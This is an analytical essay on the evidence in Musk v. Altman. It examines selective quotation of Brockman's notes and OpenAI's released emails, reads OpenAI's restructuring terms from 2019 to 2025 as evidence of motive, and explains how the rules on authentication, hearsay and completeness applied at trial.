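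OpenAI's extract from Brockman's notes replaces some text with dots, then resumes with "he was like, ok. fundraising is super hard". Gonzalez Rogers quotes a sentence from the same exhibit, missing from OpenAI's extract, in which Brockman recorded that they told Musk they wanted more results in the nonprofit and to raise money there. Musk's "ok" reads like an answer to that sentence, so the cut probably removed Brockman's record of what the founders told Musk about the nonprofit. This matters because OpenAI says in the same post that their preference for a B-corp "was not a secret", and a reader would look to the missing lines to check that claim.

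After the gap, the notes mostly describe Musk's reaction. According to Brockman, Musk was "super supportive" of their trying to raise money but thought donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. Musk also complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash. Brockman thought the meeting could not have gone better. He wrote the line about stealing the nonprofit only after that, and introduced it as "another realization from this". He added that Musk was "really not an idiot", which suggests that Brockman was considering the risk as well as the morality.

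TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* uses an ellipsis to join Brockman's line about honesty to his line about stealing, which leaves out the meeting he describes in between. In that version, "this" seems to refer to the founders' dishonesty, and Brockman appears to move from one guilty thought to the next. In the longer text, he has just come out of a friendly meeting when he writes the line about stealing.

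The fuller entry also gives some evidence of Altman's private views, which are otherwise hard to find. Brockman records him saying that if Brockman and Sutskever weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". According to Brockman, Altman added that he had views but held them weakly. This was about six weeks after Altman told Musk that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He may have been enthusiastic in September, or he may have cared more about keeping Brockman and Sutskever than about the legal form. Brockman's paraphrase of the conversation isn't enough to tell which.

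### OpenAI's own selections

OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking, but its own January 2026 post omits both lines behind the claim about greed, namely Brockman's question about $1 billion and his later remark about "making the billions". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* notes that the $1 billion question is missing. It also says OpenAI failed to address the passage about a "nasty fight", although OpenAI had printed it.

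Few readers could check OpenAI's selections against the full notes. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), the notes were still under seal in January 2026. The public therefore had only the extracts chosen by the judge, the lawyers and OpenAI. Because the two opposing sides worked from the same pages, each limited how selectively the other could quote. But neither had a reason to publish passages that helped no one, and those passages may best show what the founders were thinking about on an ordinary day.

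Brockman also wrote the notes of what Musk said, and he is a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. That is only a limited reason to doubt the notes, because he took them more than six years before Musk sued and recorded remarks that make Musk look reasonable, including an offer to give up his own title if it would attract donors. But Brockman was already in a dispute with Musk, and people remember an opponent's concessions better than the conditions attached to them. OpenAI's post also says that Musk said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and that he talked about his children controlling AGI, but it prints no document for either.

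The first release, in March 2024, was much shorter. In it, OpenAI quoted a handful of Musk's emails, some with ellipses in the middle of sentences, and said that in late 2017 he had wanted a for-profit company with "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO". *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) largely followed OpenAI's interpretation of the emails. VentureBeat's *OpenAI intends to move to dismiss all claims of Elon Musk's lawsuit* described them as "heavily redacted", while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk, saying he supported its for-profit ambitions* (2024) called them "partly redacted".

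OpenAI was also using the emails as a threat, so it did not choose them to be representative. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI warned Musk to expect more embarrassing documents if he let the case reach discovery, and inferred that the company had shown only a small part of what it held.

The December 2024 release is far better, because OpenAI printed whole chains of emails under its own summaries and a reader can compare the two. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* described it as an attempt to repeat the effect of the March release. Several of the summaries are harsher than the emails. "Initial board control" in March became "absolute control" in December, a phrase that comes from Brockman and Sutskever's complaint rather than from Musk's requests. OpenAI quoted Musk as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and left out "but this will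 change quickly". The board rules he proposed make that promise weaker than it sounds, but the summary should have included it.

OpenAI also wrote that in September 2017 "we rejected Elon's terms," but the email beneath that statement doesn't reject them. In it, Brockman and Sutskever said they were close to a final commitment, set out their concerns, and asked whether all four founders could meet that day. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. The difference matters to OpenAI's argument because a principled refusal makes the founders look better than a nervous request for another meeting that their donor turned down.

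The summary leaves out Altman. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told him that they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgements, that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and that they weren't sure AGI was his main motivation. To its credit, OpenAI printed these passages, but its commentary quotes only the criticism of Musk. This makes the dispute look as if it was only about Musk, when the two founders distrusted both of the men who wanted the top job.

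Many of the redactions in the December release cover only a name or an address, but others cover whole lines. One comes directly after Brockman's three-stage plan of July 2017, where he might have explained or qualified the move to a for-profit. Another comes just before his January 2018 passage about the moral high ground. The hidden text may be about unrelated matters such as suppliers or staff, but readers can't check.

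The release also has a larger, unmarked gap between September 20, 2017, and January 31, 2018. It omits Zilis's messages of September 22, in which she told Musk that the others wanted to keep the nonprofit, and everything from the weeks when Brockman was writing about lies. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which combines documents from the lawsuit with those that OpenAI published, includes her messages. OpenAI published some of the missing autumn material thirteen months after the release, once Musk's lawyers had quoted from it.

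The public copy of OpenAI's October 2025 motion is also incomplete, and more visibly so. OpenAI wrote that by 2017 it clearly needed more capital than donations could provide, but the next several lines are blank, as is most of Musk's deposition testimony. OpenAI's lawyers also called the assurances of September 2017 "at best, expressions of present feeling" in the motion. That defence works only if the founders had those feelings at the time, and Brockman's phrase about "still wanting" the for-profit is a reason to doubt that he did.

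OpenAI's current page on the dispute, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, is less useful as evidence. OpenAI attributes Musk's lawsuits to jealousy, regret and a wish to damage a competitor, but provides no private writing to support this. It also says the jury found against him after weighing all the evidence, without mentioning that he lost because he sued too late.

### How one sentence changed as people copied it

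Journalists and lawyers changed the wording of these documents as well as the context. Brockman's line about being committed to the nonprofit appeared in at least six versions within a few months.

| Version | How it opens | The sentence after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's extract from the notes | "cannot say that we are committed" | "don't wanna say that we're committed" |
| Musk's filing, as OpenAI reprinted it | the same, with a capital C in brackets | the same |
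| The January 2026 order (FindLaw) | the same as the notes | "don't want to say that we're committed" |
| Bloomberg Law | the same as the notes | "don't want to say", as in the order |
| Tom's Hardware | the same as the notes | "don't want to say", with commas in place of full stops |
| Roytburg | "[He] cannot say that we are committed" | left out |

Changing "wanna" to "want to" does not alter the meaning, but it helps trace copies. Musk's lawyers and OpenAI agree on "wanna", so Brockman almost certainly typed that. The news reports with "want to" must have taken it from the order. Their agreement is no extra evidence about the notes, because none of the reporters had looked at them.

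Other changes do alter the meaning. Besides adding the "He", Roytburg moved Brockman's words about a "nasty fight" into the later entry about making billions, so that Brockman seems to weigh a fortune against the trouble of getting it. She also placed the founders' assurances to Musk at a meeting on November 6, but the messages that Musk's lawyers relied on date from September.

Brockman wrote that it was "not super clear how we get there", meaning to a B-corp. Tom's Hardware left out the "not", which makes him seem to have a plan when he was unsure how to proceed. According to the article's headline, he was plotting with Altman, but Brockman's notes from the same day record Altman saying that he would prefer to keep Musk involved.

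Courtroom reports may also get the exact wording wrong, because reporters type what they hear. The judge quotes the later entry as "it would be nice to be making the billions". AIChief's *His story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him*, a repost of The Verge's live coverage, has "making money for us sounds great and all". These are probably two sentences from the same entry. If so, the second sentence matters because "for us" makes it harder to argue that Brockman was thinking only about OpenAI's budget. But Lopatto (2026), also reporting live for The Verge, has "making *the* money for us", so an argument that depends on the words "for us" needs to be checked against the original page.

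### Readers who distrust Altman and still prefer his account

Some of OpenAI's critics find its version of the split persuasive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* discusses a New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Mowshowitz writes that Altman lies "quite a lot", and he calls the 2025 restructuring part of the second largest theft in human history. Yet he finds the article's account of the break with Musk consistent with Altman's version and inconsistent with Musk's, and he judges Altman's version "the more accurate one". His hostility to Altman makes this judgment more credible than it would be from a friend, although he was relying on the magazine's reporting and his own earlier understanding.

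Fred Lambert, a journalist who covers Tesla, reached a similar view when the first emails came out. Fortune quotes him as having "real issues" with Musk's position because Musk had attacked OpenAI for months over a for-profit move that he himself had agreed to, "though only if he was in control".

Lopatto's reaction at the trial was more divided. She was willing to believe Brockman's explanation that the line about stealing the nonprofit referred to removing Musk from the board, but found it harder to believe that the line about making money was only about disappointing fundraising. She was sensible to judge each explanation on its merits. The fuller record is fairly good evidence against a secret plan, but there is almost none in it against the charge of personal ambition.

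None of these readers clears Altman of wanting control for himself. The New Yorker article, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that Altman made a private pact with Brockman and Sutskever that he would become chief executive and would resign if the two of them ever thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact existed, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed that he had taken the job as part of a bargain. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had asked Altman why the title mattered so much to him. In the exchange OpenAI published, his only reply was that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

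## The view that motives should be inferred from decisions and legal terms

Some readers would have given little weight to a fuller answer from Altman. They infer an organisation's motives from what it bound itself to do, what it gave up, and what it did when money and its mission conflicted. They may use a private remark to help explain a decision, but they don't let it outweigh the decision itself.

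Several of OpenAI's critics infer its motives from its decisions and legal terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) is signed by Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. They compare eight features of OpenAI's old structure, its first restructuring proposal and the final deal, using mostly announcements and legal filings. In their view, OpenAI's leaders "implicitly claimed that these guardrails are unnecessary" by proposing the change, regardless of what anyone said about it in private.

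Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because there is no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That is slightly too strong, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for a few days in 2023. But Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified to growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the business, according to Piedmont Exedra.

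### Whose motive is it?

The main argument for this approach is that a group may not have a motive in the way a person does. Legal scholars know this problem well because judges often ask what a legislature intended. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it". *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) explains the two parts of the argument. First, majority preferences can run in a circle, so the result depends on who decides the order of the votes. Second, legislators may vote for the same bill for different or even opposite reasons. One may think the policy will work, while another thinks it won't but wants to look as if he has done something.

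In a hypothetical example of this circular reasoning, three founders must choose between staying a nonprofit, becoming a company and joining a larger firm.

| Founder | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Nonprofit | Company | Larger firm |
| Ben | Company | Larger firm | Nonprofit |
| Cal | Larger firm | Nonprofit | Company |

Ana and Cal prefer the nonprofit to the company. Ana and Ben prefer the company to the larger firm, and Ben and Cal prefer the larger firm to the nonprofit. Every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one. If the founders vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Ben can get his company by proposing that they first choose between the nonprofit and the larger firm. A historian who later found Ben's diary would learn why he wanted a company, but the group became a company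 because of the order of the votes.

OpenAI's founders were probably not caught in a circle like this in 2017, since Brockman and Sutskever both leaned towards a PBC and Altman was willing to go along. All three could have voted for one, but their motives differed. In Brockman's notes, Altman mainly wants to keep the other two happy. Brockman wanted Musk out, while Sutskever, in a line that OpenAI quotes from the same entry, felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

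A group can even adopt a plan that every member rejects. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three would vote against the sacrifice, but each condition has the support of two workers. If the chair takes a vote on each condition separately and derives the decision from the results, they give up the pay rise, although no worker accepts all the reasons for doing so. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that a group can't be sure of both following its members' views on every question and remaining consistent.

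Pettit adds that this can happen slowly, when a group's earlier decisions dictate its answer to a later question. OpenAI may have arrived at its 2019 structure this way. Its leaders had publicly committed to a nonprofit's mission and had concluded that they needed billions of dollars that only investors would provide. Those positions lead fairly naturally to a company that takes investment under a nonprofit's control, though no founder asks for such a company in the published extracts from 2017.

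Doerfler accepts that Congress has few intentions as a body but thinks companies are different, because their members delegate. If a company's general counsel intends to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle it, even if nobody else there has heard of the suit, because the others have agreed to leave legal strategy to that officer. So one person's private words can sometimes show an organisation's motive, if that person had authority over the decision. The four founders negotiated OpenAI's structure among themselves in 2017, and none of them could decide it for the others. Brockman's notes are therefore good evidence about Brockman but only weak evidence about OpenAI. Altman's messages to Microsoft in 2022 are better evidence about the company, because he was chief executive and was dealing with an investor.

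A more practical objection comes from *Accounting for groups*, a study of how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgements. It found that behaviour which looked like the work of a group mind could be explained in terms of individual members once the researchers examined the board's deliberations. This weakens the case for ignoring internal papers. It also favours records of a board's discussions over any one member's diary, because those records would show how the members' reasons combined.

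Victoria Nourse, a law professor, argues in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* that groups act and make decisions, and that anyone looking for a group's intent should look for the meaning of those decisions, not for "imagined minds". One of her principles in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* is that later decisions about a text override earlier ones. Applied to OpenAI, this would make the 2019 partnership terms a better guide than the 2017 notes to what the organisation decided, though not necessarily to why it did so.

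Solan lists the usual complaints about using a legislature's records as evidence of its intent: the legislature never enacted the records, someone may have planted them to influence judges, and they don't represent every member's view. The first and third complaints also apply to Brockman's notes, since OpenAI never adopted them and he was one of four founders. But the worry about planting applies much more to a press release than to a private file.

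### The cap and the transfer of 2019

OpenAI's 2019 profit cap is weaker evidence than it first appears that the company's leaders put the mission ahead of money. People who only wanted to get rich would not normally promise their surplus to a charity. But the cap was very high, at more than $250 billion, and Musk called it "illusory", according to the order on FindLaw.

How much OpenAI's founders gave up with the cap depends on what they expected. Giving up everything above $250 billion would be no sacrifice to someone who expected an ordinary software company, which would never earn that much, but it would be a real one to someone who expected AGI to arrive and be enormously profitable. The founders often wrote as if they expected the latter, so the cap is some evidence against pure greed. It would be stronger evidence if they had set it at a level that an ordinary successful company might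 reach.

The limits on Microsoft's returns are easier to interpret because they changed over time. Its first $1 billion, in 2019, could return up to $20 billion, the $2 billion it added in 2021 up to $12 billion, and the $10 billion it added in 2023 up to $60 billion. The limit therefore fell from twenty times the investment to six. This drop is equally consistent with a wish to keep more for the nonprofit and with an ordinary company getting better terms as its prospects improved. But the 2023 limit was also set to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years. That growth is much easier to explain as something a large investor wanted than as a way of saving money for charity.

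The best evidence for a sincere motive in the old structure is the term that excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and reserved it for the nonprofit to govern. Not For Private Gain points out that, under this term, OpenAI might never sell AGI if that was best for humanity. An investor would have paid a good deal to remove the exclusion, and leaders who cared only for money had no obvious reason to insist on it.

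In July 2019, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one of its models for a year, and agreed not to make that model open source in the meantime. OpenAI therefore chose money over its founders' stated aim of open-sourcing their technology. But the deal covered only one model for one year, and a lab that needed billions for computing might have made the same choice in good faith.

The transfer of all the staff and "substantially all" of the intellectual property would make sense if OpenAI needed investors, since few people would put billions into a company whose researchers and research belonged to somebody else. It would also make sense if the leaders wanted to give themselves and their staff valuable stakes, which a nonprofit cannot do. But it counts against the idea that the company was a side business meant to fund a research charity. After 2019 the nonprofit had control and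 a claim on distant profits but did little of the work itself. News reports in 2023 put its stake in the company at about 2%.

Experts at the trial disagreed about how unusual this was. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired, testified that OpenAI's practices were inconsistent with the customs of nonprofits, according to Local News Matters. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer testifying for OpenAI, had found that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that most of the nonprofits he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own. He also gave the example of a trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger Hershey candy company.

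Hemel's figures show that having a for-profit subsidiary is almost no evidence of motive, because nearly every large charity has one. They are less helpful for interpreting the transfer of a charity's own staff and research into a new company. That is quite different from owning a candy company, and a count of subsidiaries doesn't show how many charities have done it.

### The February 2022 plan

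Altman gave Microsoft two reasons for the plan to take the nonprofit out of formal control: to deal with the challenges of OpenAI's unusual structure "as we become a more commercial effort", and "to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is a term from US tax law, under which a charity must serve the public and can lose its tax exemption if it does too much for private investors or insiders.

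A lawyer could reasonably worry about this, because the more money OpenAI made for Microsoft and its own staff, the harder it would be to argue that the charity in charge was working for the public. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by limiting what investors earned. Instead, it planned to end the charity's control, which would not have limited those earnings.

The plan is therefore consistent with legal caution, a wish to make the business easier to run, and a need for more capital. It counts against the claim that OpenAI's leaders valued nonprofit control as a safeguard, or at least that Altman did by then. It is weaker evidence of personal greed, because the quoted passages don't discuss anyone's own stake. Altman was also writing to an investor, who would have been glad to hear that the nonprofit might step back.

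Altman shared the plan nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and 21 months before the board dismissed him. Neither ChatGPT's sudden commercial success nor the dismissal can therefore have been the original reason for wanting to remove the nonprofit from control, although both may have strengthened that wish later.

The plan is a difficult case for people who give decisions more weight than words. OpenAI did not carry it out at the time, so it remained a proposal. To learn its purpose, readers have to rely on a confidential explanation that became public through a lawsuit. Without the phrase about private benefit risk, they could easily have attributed the plan to ambition.

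### The 2025 agreements

OpenAI made a similar proposal publicly in December 2024. A PBC would run the business, while a separate nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped this plan under pressure from the two attorneys general, so the abandoned proposal is better evidence of what its leaders wanted than the final structure is. The proposal came almost three years after the plan that Altman shared with Microsoft, which suggests a settled preference for a business that the nonprofit did not control.

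OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Attorney General Bonta, says that a group of nonprofits and labour leaders had "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. A letter to an official who can take the writer to court is poor evidence of motive, because a company would send much the same letter whether or not it was sincere.

The final terms are much stricter than the December proposal. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. It also needs that approval to issue other shares that carry a vote on directors, with a narrow exception for acquisitions. The PBC must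 give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The agreement also gives Bonta's office the means to enforce these terms. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. A San Francisco court will hear any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

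These terms are better evidence of the attorneys general's motives than of OpenAI's. Even the attorneys general had more than one purpose, since the first promise in the California agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI's acceptance shows that it wanted the restructuring enough to accept the oversight. This fits a pressing need for capital, and it counts against the idea that the leaders would refuse any deal that left the nonprofit in charge. But OpenAI may have faced a lawsuit if it had refused. Fortune (2025) reported Bonta's promise that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan, and this promise was valuable to OpenAI only because he could have opposed the plan in court.

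The nonprofit's right to appoint the PBC's directors is the clearest example of one term with several possible motives. It looks like a concession to the mission, but it could also be a defense against a takeover or shareholder pressure. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit in February 2025, nearly three months before it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The newspaper explained that such powers could fend off a hostile takeover by Musk, and that companies often use them to entrench their founders. If the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the business, the right to appoint protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft and does little for the public.

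Some of the terms are also weaker than they first appear. The nonprofit has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be difficult in practice because, based on holdings at closing, it would take about nine-tenths of the shares not held by the nonprofit, including Microsoft's.

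OpenAI must publish its Charter, which commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. But the Charter is not in the certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concludes that the commitment doesn't legally bind the PBC. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. The safety committee's exact powers are in a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published when the agreement was signed. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in putting the mission first, which the PBC's own compliance officer will help provide.

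None of this proves bad faith. Lawyers on both sides draft terms they can accept, and the talks were private, so outsiders can't tell which weaknesses OpenAI insisted on and which the attorneys general never thought to challenge.

### What a costly promise can show

The best reply to these objections is that an expensive promise is harder to fake than a sentence in an email. Altman could easily express enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure whether or not he felt it. A company's promise is good evidence of sincerity when it would be too expensive for a company that cared only about profit, and when someone else can enforce it.

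By this standard, the 2019 profit cap was a promise that was easy to make but became harder to keep as OpenAI grew. The value of the Foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion by October 2025. At that size, investors had good reason to want the cap gone, and OpenAI removed it in a restructuring that also dropped the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit. This is fairly strong evidence that the 2019 commitments were too weak to survive a conflict with the need to attract capital.

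Removing the profit caps is weaker evidence that nobody meant them in 2019. People can make a promise sincerely and give it up later when it becomes expensive, especially if the leadership has changed. The nonprofit also got a much larger ordinary stake in return, plus a warrant that gives it a right to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain could not assess whether this was a fair exchange, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the warrant or of the old caps. It also raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

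The power to halt a release is a more expensive promise, since delaying a major model could cost OpenAI a great deal, and the attorneys general can go to court if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty. But OpenAI made this promise under pressure, and later compliance is harder to interpret because others can enforce it. If the committee stops a dangerous model, the directors may care about safety, or they may fear a lawsuit if they allow its release. Enforceable terms are good for the public because they work whatever the directors' motives are.

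OpenAI's actions beyond its obligations are better evidence of its motives than its compliance. The agreements required it to appoint, within a year, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, a month before the deadline. Because the appointment was required, it is weak evidence by itself. The choice of a safety researcher is stronger evidence, since OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone who knew nothing about safety.

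Not For Private Gain suggests other signs, including full-time staff for the safety committee and a chief executive for the nonprofit who is independent of the business. Both would mean spending money or giving up influence, and the agreements don't explicitly require either. It also calls for OpenAI to publish the warrant's terms and the document that defines the committee's powers. Publishing them would do OpenAI very little harm if the terms are as favourable to the nonprofit as the company suggests, so a long refusal would be more informative than a prompt release.

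## How a court tests documents and what Musk v. Altman decided

OpenAI can choose which of its internal documents to publish, but in Musk's lawsuit Judge Gonzalez Rogers used the US Federal Rules of Evidence to decide which ones the jury could see. Some of these rules exist because a trial is short and jurors can't look things up. Others deal with problems that anyone reading old emails will have, so readers outside court can use them too.

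A judge who admits expert testimony, emails or notes has not decided that they are accurate, and jurors still decide how much weight to give them. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions, relying partly on a draft table of shareholdings that the founders had made in 2017. The defendants objected that he had cherry-picked his factors. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that this objection could lead jurors to give his figures less weight but did not justify excluding his testimony.

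### Authentication

Under Rule 901, the side that offers a document must present enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that the document is what that side says it is. Lawyers usually do this through a witness who wrote or received the document. They can also point to its contents, such as details that only one person knew, or to technical records of the account it came from. The rule protects against forgeries, altered copies and papers attributed to the wrong person.

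Brockman's notes were easy to authenticate. The defendants produced them in discovery, and Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman in a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial. In her January 2026 order, published by FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers cites his testimony beside two of the passages she quotes: the September entry with the $1 billion question and the November line about wanting the b-corp. This suggests that he did not deny writing them. She also observed that the parties disagreed about how to interpret the exhibits but not about whether they existed. OpenAI then published parts of the notes, and Brockman defended them at trial. Brockman, OpenAI and Musk have therefore all treated the notes as genuine, which is about as strong as the authentication of a private document can be.

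Authentication settles only a little, though. We know that Brockman wrote the September entry, but not on which day. Authentication also covers only the exhibit, not later copies, so a reader who takes a line from a news article that dropped the word "not" is relying on text that nobody has authenticated. Outside court, it helps to ask who has vouched for a document, and whether anyone with a reason to deny it has had the chance. An author's acknowledgment under oath settles whether a document is authentic, while an author's silence is much weaker support.

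### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered in court to prove that what it says is true. Courts distrust it because the speaker was usually not under oath and the other side can't question them about what they saw or meant. Rule 801 defines hearsay, and Rule 802 excludes it unless an exception applies.

Rule 801 exempts a party's own statements from the hearsay rule when his opponent offers them. The reason is that a party doesn't need to cross-examine himself and can testify to explain what he meant, not that people are candid in private. Musk could use Brockman's notes because Brockman was a defendant, and the court's admitting them is not evidence that they were honest or accurate.

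The exemption also covers what employees write, while employed, about matters within their jobs. Litigants usually rely on this provision to use one officer's words against a company, but those words don't by themselves show that the company shared the officer's wishes.

The exemption also covers only statements offered against the side that made them. Musk could offer Brockman's words to prove that what they said was true, and OpenAI could do the same with Musk's, but neither side could use the exemption for its own people's helpful remarks. Each side therefore had good reason to build its case from the other's most awkward writings. Anyone who knows the founders only from the exhibits will probably think worse of all of them than their complete files would justify.

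Rule 803 lists hearsay exceptions that apply regardless of who is suing whom. The one most relevant to motives covers statements of what a person wanted, intended or planned when they spoke or wrote. Courts consider these statements fairly reliable because the person doesn't have to remember anything and has had little time to invent a story. The exception does not cover a statement of memory or belief that a lawyer offers to prove the fact remembered or believed.

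Brockman's notes contain both kinds of sentence. He was recording a present wish, at least for himself, when he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". His remark that they "weren't honest" was a judgement about how they had treated Musk, or how they would have treated him if they later converted. Musk could use both lines because Brockman was his opponent, but the second depends on Brockman's memory and judgement as well as his sincerity.

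A reader can apply the same distinction to any private document. It is good evidence of what its author wanted when writing it, weaker evidence of what happened at a meeting, and weaker still of what a colleague wanted. Brockman's "we" is therefore good evidence of what Brockman wanted, but it is evidence of what Sutskever wanted only so far as Brockman understood him.

Zilis's messages of September 22, 2017, are harder to use because in them she told Musk what Brockman and Sutskever had told her. If a lawyer offers the messages only to show what Musk heard, the hearsay rule doesn't bar them, because that purpose doesn't depend on whether her report was accurate. To prove that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep the nonprofit, the lawyer would need separate grounds for admitting her report and their original words.

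Musk tried to keep his relationship with Zilis out of the trial. His lawyer described it as "at times a romantic relationship". Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI ask about it because it was "highly relevant" to whether jurors should believe Zilis and to her role in carrying messages between Musk and OpenAI. The same caution applies to her emails, because a go-between with ties to both sides may soften what she passes on, even if she doesn't want to mislead anyone.

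It also matters what someone uses a document to prove. Scott's email about OpenAI's donors could help show what Microsoft knew even if he was wrong about them. In January, Gonzalez Rogers also relied on notes of an October 2020 meeting, in which Microsoft executives talked about not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The quotation has no object, so the judge supplied one, "presumably" OpenAI. She was probably right, since Nadella spoke at the same meeting of the need to think through Musk's views on "closed openai", but the most striking part of the quotation, the apparent admission that Microsoft effectively owned OpenAI, depends on the word she added.

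### News reports and official decisions

Gonzalez Rogers gave her clearest rulings on hearsay in March 2026, when each side asked her to exclude some of the other's evidence. OpenAI objected to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal and return. Musk's lawyers said they would not introduce the article, but they wanted to use deposition testimony in which Tasha McCauley, the former director, answered questions about it. The judge excluded that testimony because neither McCauley nor any other trial witness had written the article, so reading it aloud to her would have brought it in by a "backdoor".

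The judge allowed testimony about another article, which McCauley and Helen Toner had written for The Economist in May 2024. Musk's lawyers had asked Toner about her own words in it. The rulings differed because OpenAI could question Toner about what she had written but could not question the Journal's sources. Neither ruling depended on which article was more accurate.

A reader can keep using the Journal's article and still learn from the ruling. A former director's agreement with a news report adds almost nothing unless she saw the events herself, in which case her own account is the better evidence.

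The judge also excluded social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. Musk said he wanted them for a different purpose, to show that he had no reason to discover earlier that OpenAI was changing into a business. But he had told the court that in 2023 he concluded OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and hired lawyers to look into his claims. The posts couldn't explain the timing of that discovery because they were written the following year.

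The same reasoning worked against OpenAI when it wanted to show the jury that neither attorney general had objected to its 2025 restructuring. Musk asked the judge to exclude this evidence. She let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had negotiated with both offices, but not what the attorneys general had decided. The press releases were hearsay, and no exception applied. Under one of its clauses, the agreement with California has no effect on other cases. No one from either office was going to testify, so jurors would have heard only OpenAI's account of a private negotiation, and Musk's lawyers could not have questioned anyone from the other side.

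She treated the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal in much the same way. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, which she thought neither surprising nor controversial, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation that OpenAI relied on. She would not let the company strengthen its case by describing the scope or nature of the investigation, because testing that description would have required a "mini-trial" on the investigation.

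Her concern about time applies least to readers, who, unlike the jurors, can spend a week reading the California agreement and judging its terms. Her reluctance to accept a conclusion without the evidence behind it is still useful to them. An attorney general's decision not to object shows that the office accepted the deal under its own legal standards, but it is very weak evidence of why OpenAI wanted the deal.

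The March rulings left open some of what jurors would hear. If one side raised an excluded subject, the other could ask the judge to reconsider the exclusion. Lawyers could also use excluded material to challenge a witness's truthfulness after discussing it with the judge.

### Completeness and unfair prejudice

Rule 106 addresses selective quotation. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require it to introduce any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness jurors should consider at the same time. Since a 2023 amendment, the court can admit the added material even if it would otherwise be hearsay. The timing matters because a correction two days later may not undo the jurors' first impression.

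The notes of the September 2017 call show how the rule could work. If Musk's lawyers had read jurors only the words "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", OpenAI could have asked that they also hear the start of the sentence, in which Musk wanted to "transition from non-profit". It could not have demanded Brockman's entire notebook on the same ground. The rule covers only what is needed to understand the part already introduced, which would exclude a page about an unrelated meeting.

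Readers can follow the same practice by finding the whole sentence and then the messages on either side of it. The rule also suggests that criticism of an excerpt is serious when the missing words change the meaning. An ellipsis alone doesn't show that an excerpt is misleading, since every quotation leaves something out. But the rule depends on an opponent who wants the missing passage, so a passage that helps neither side may never come out.

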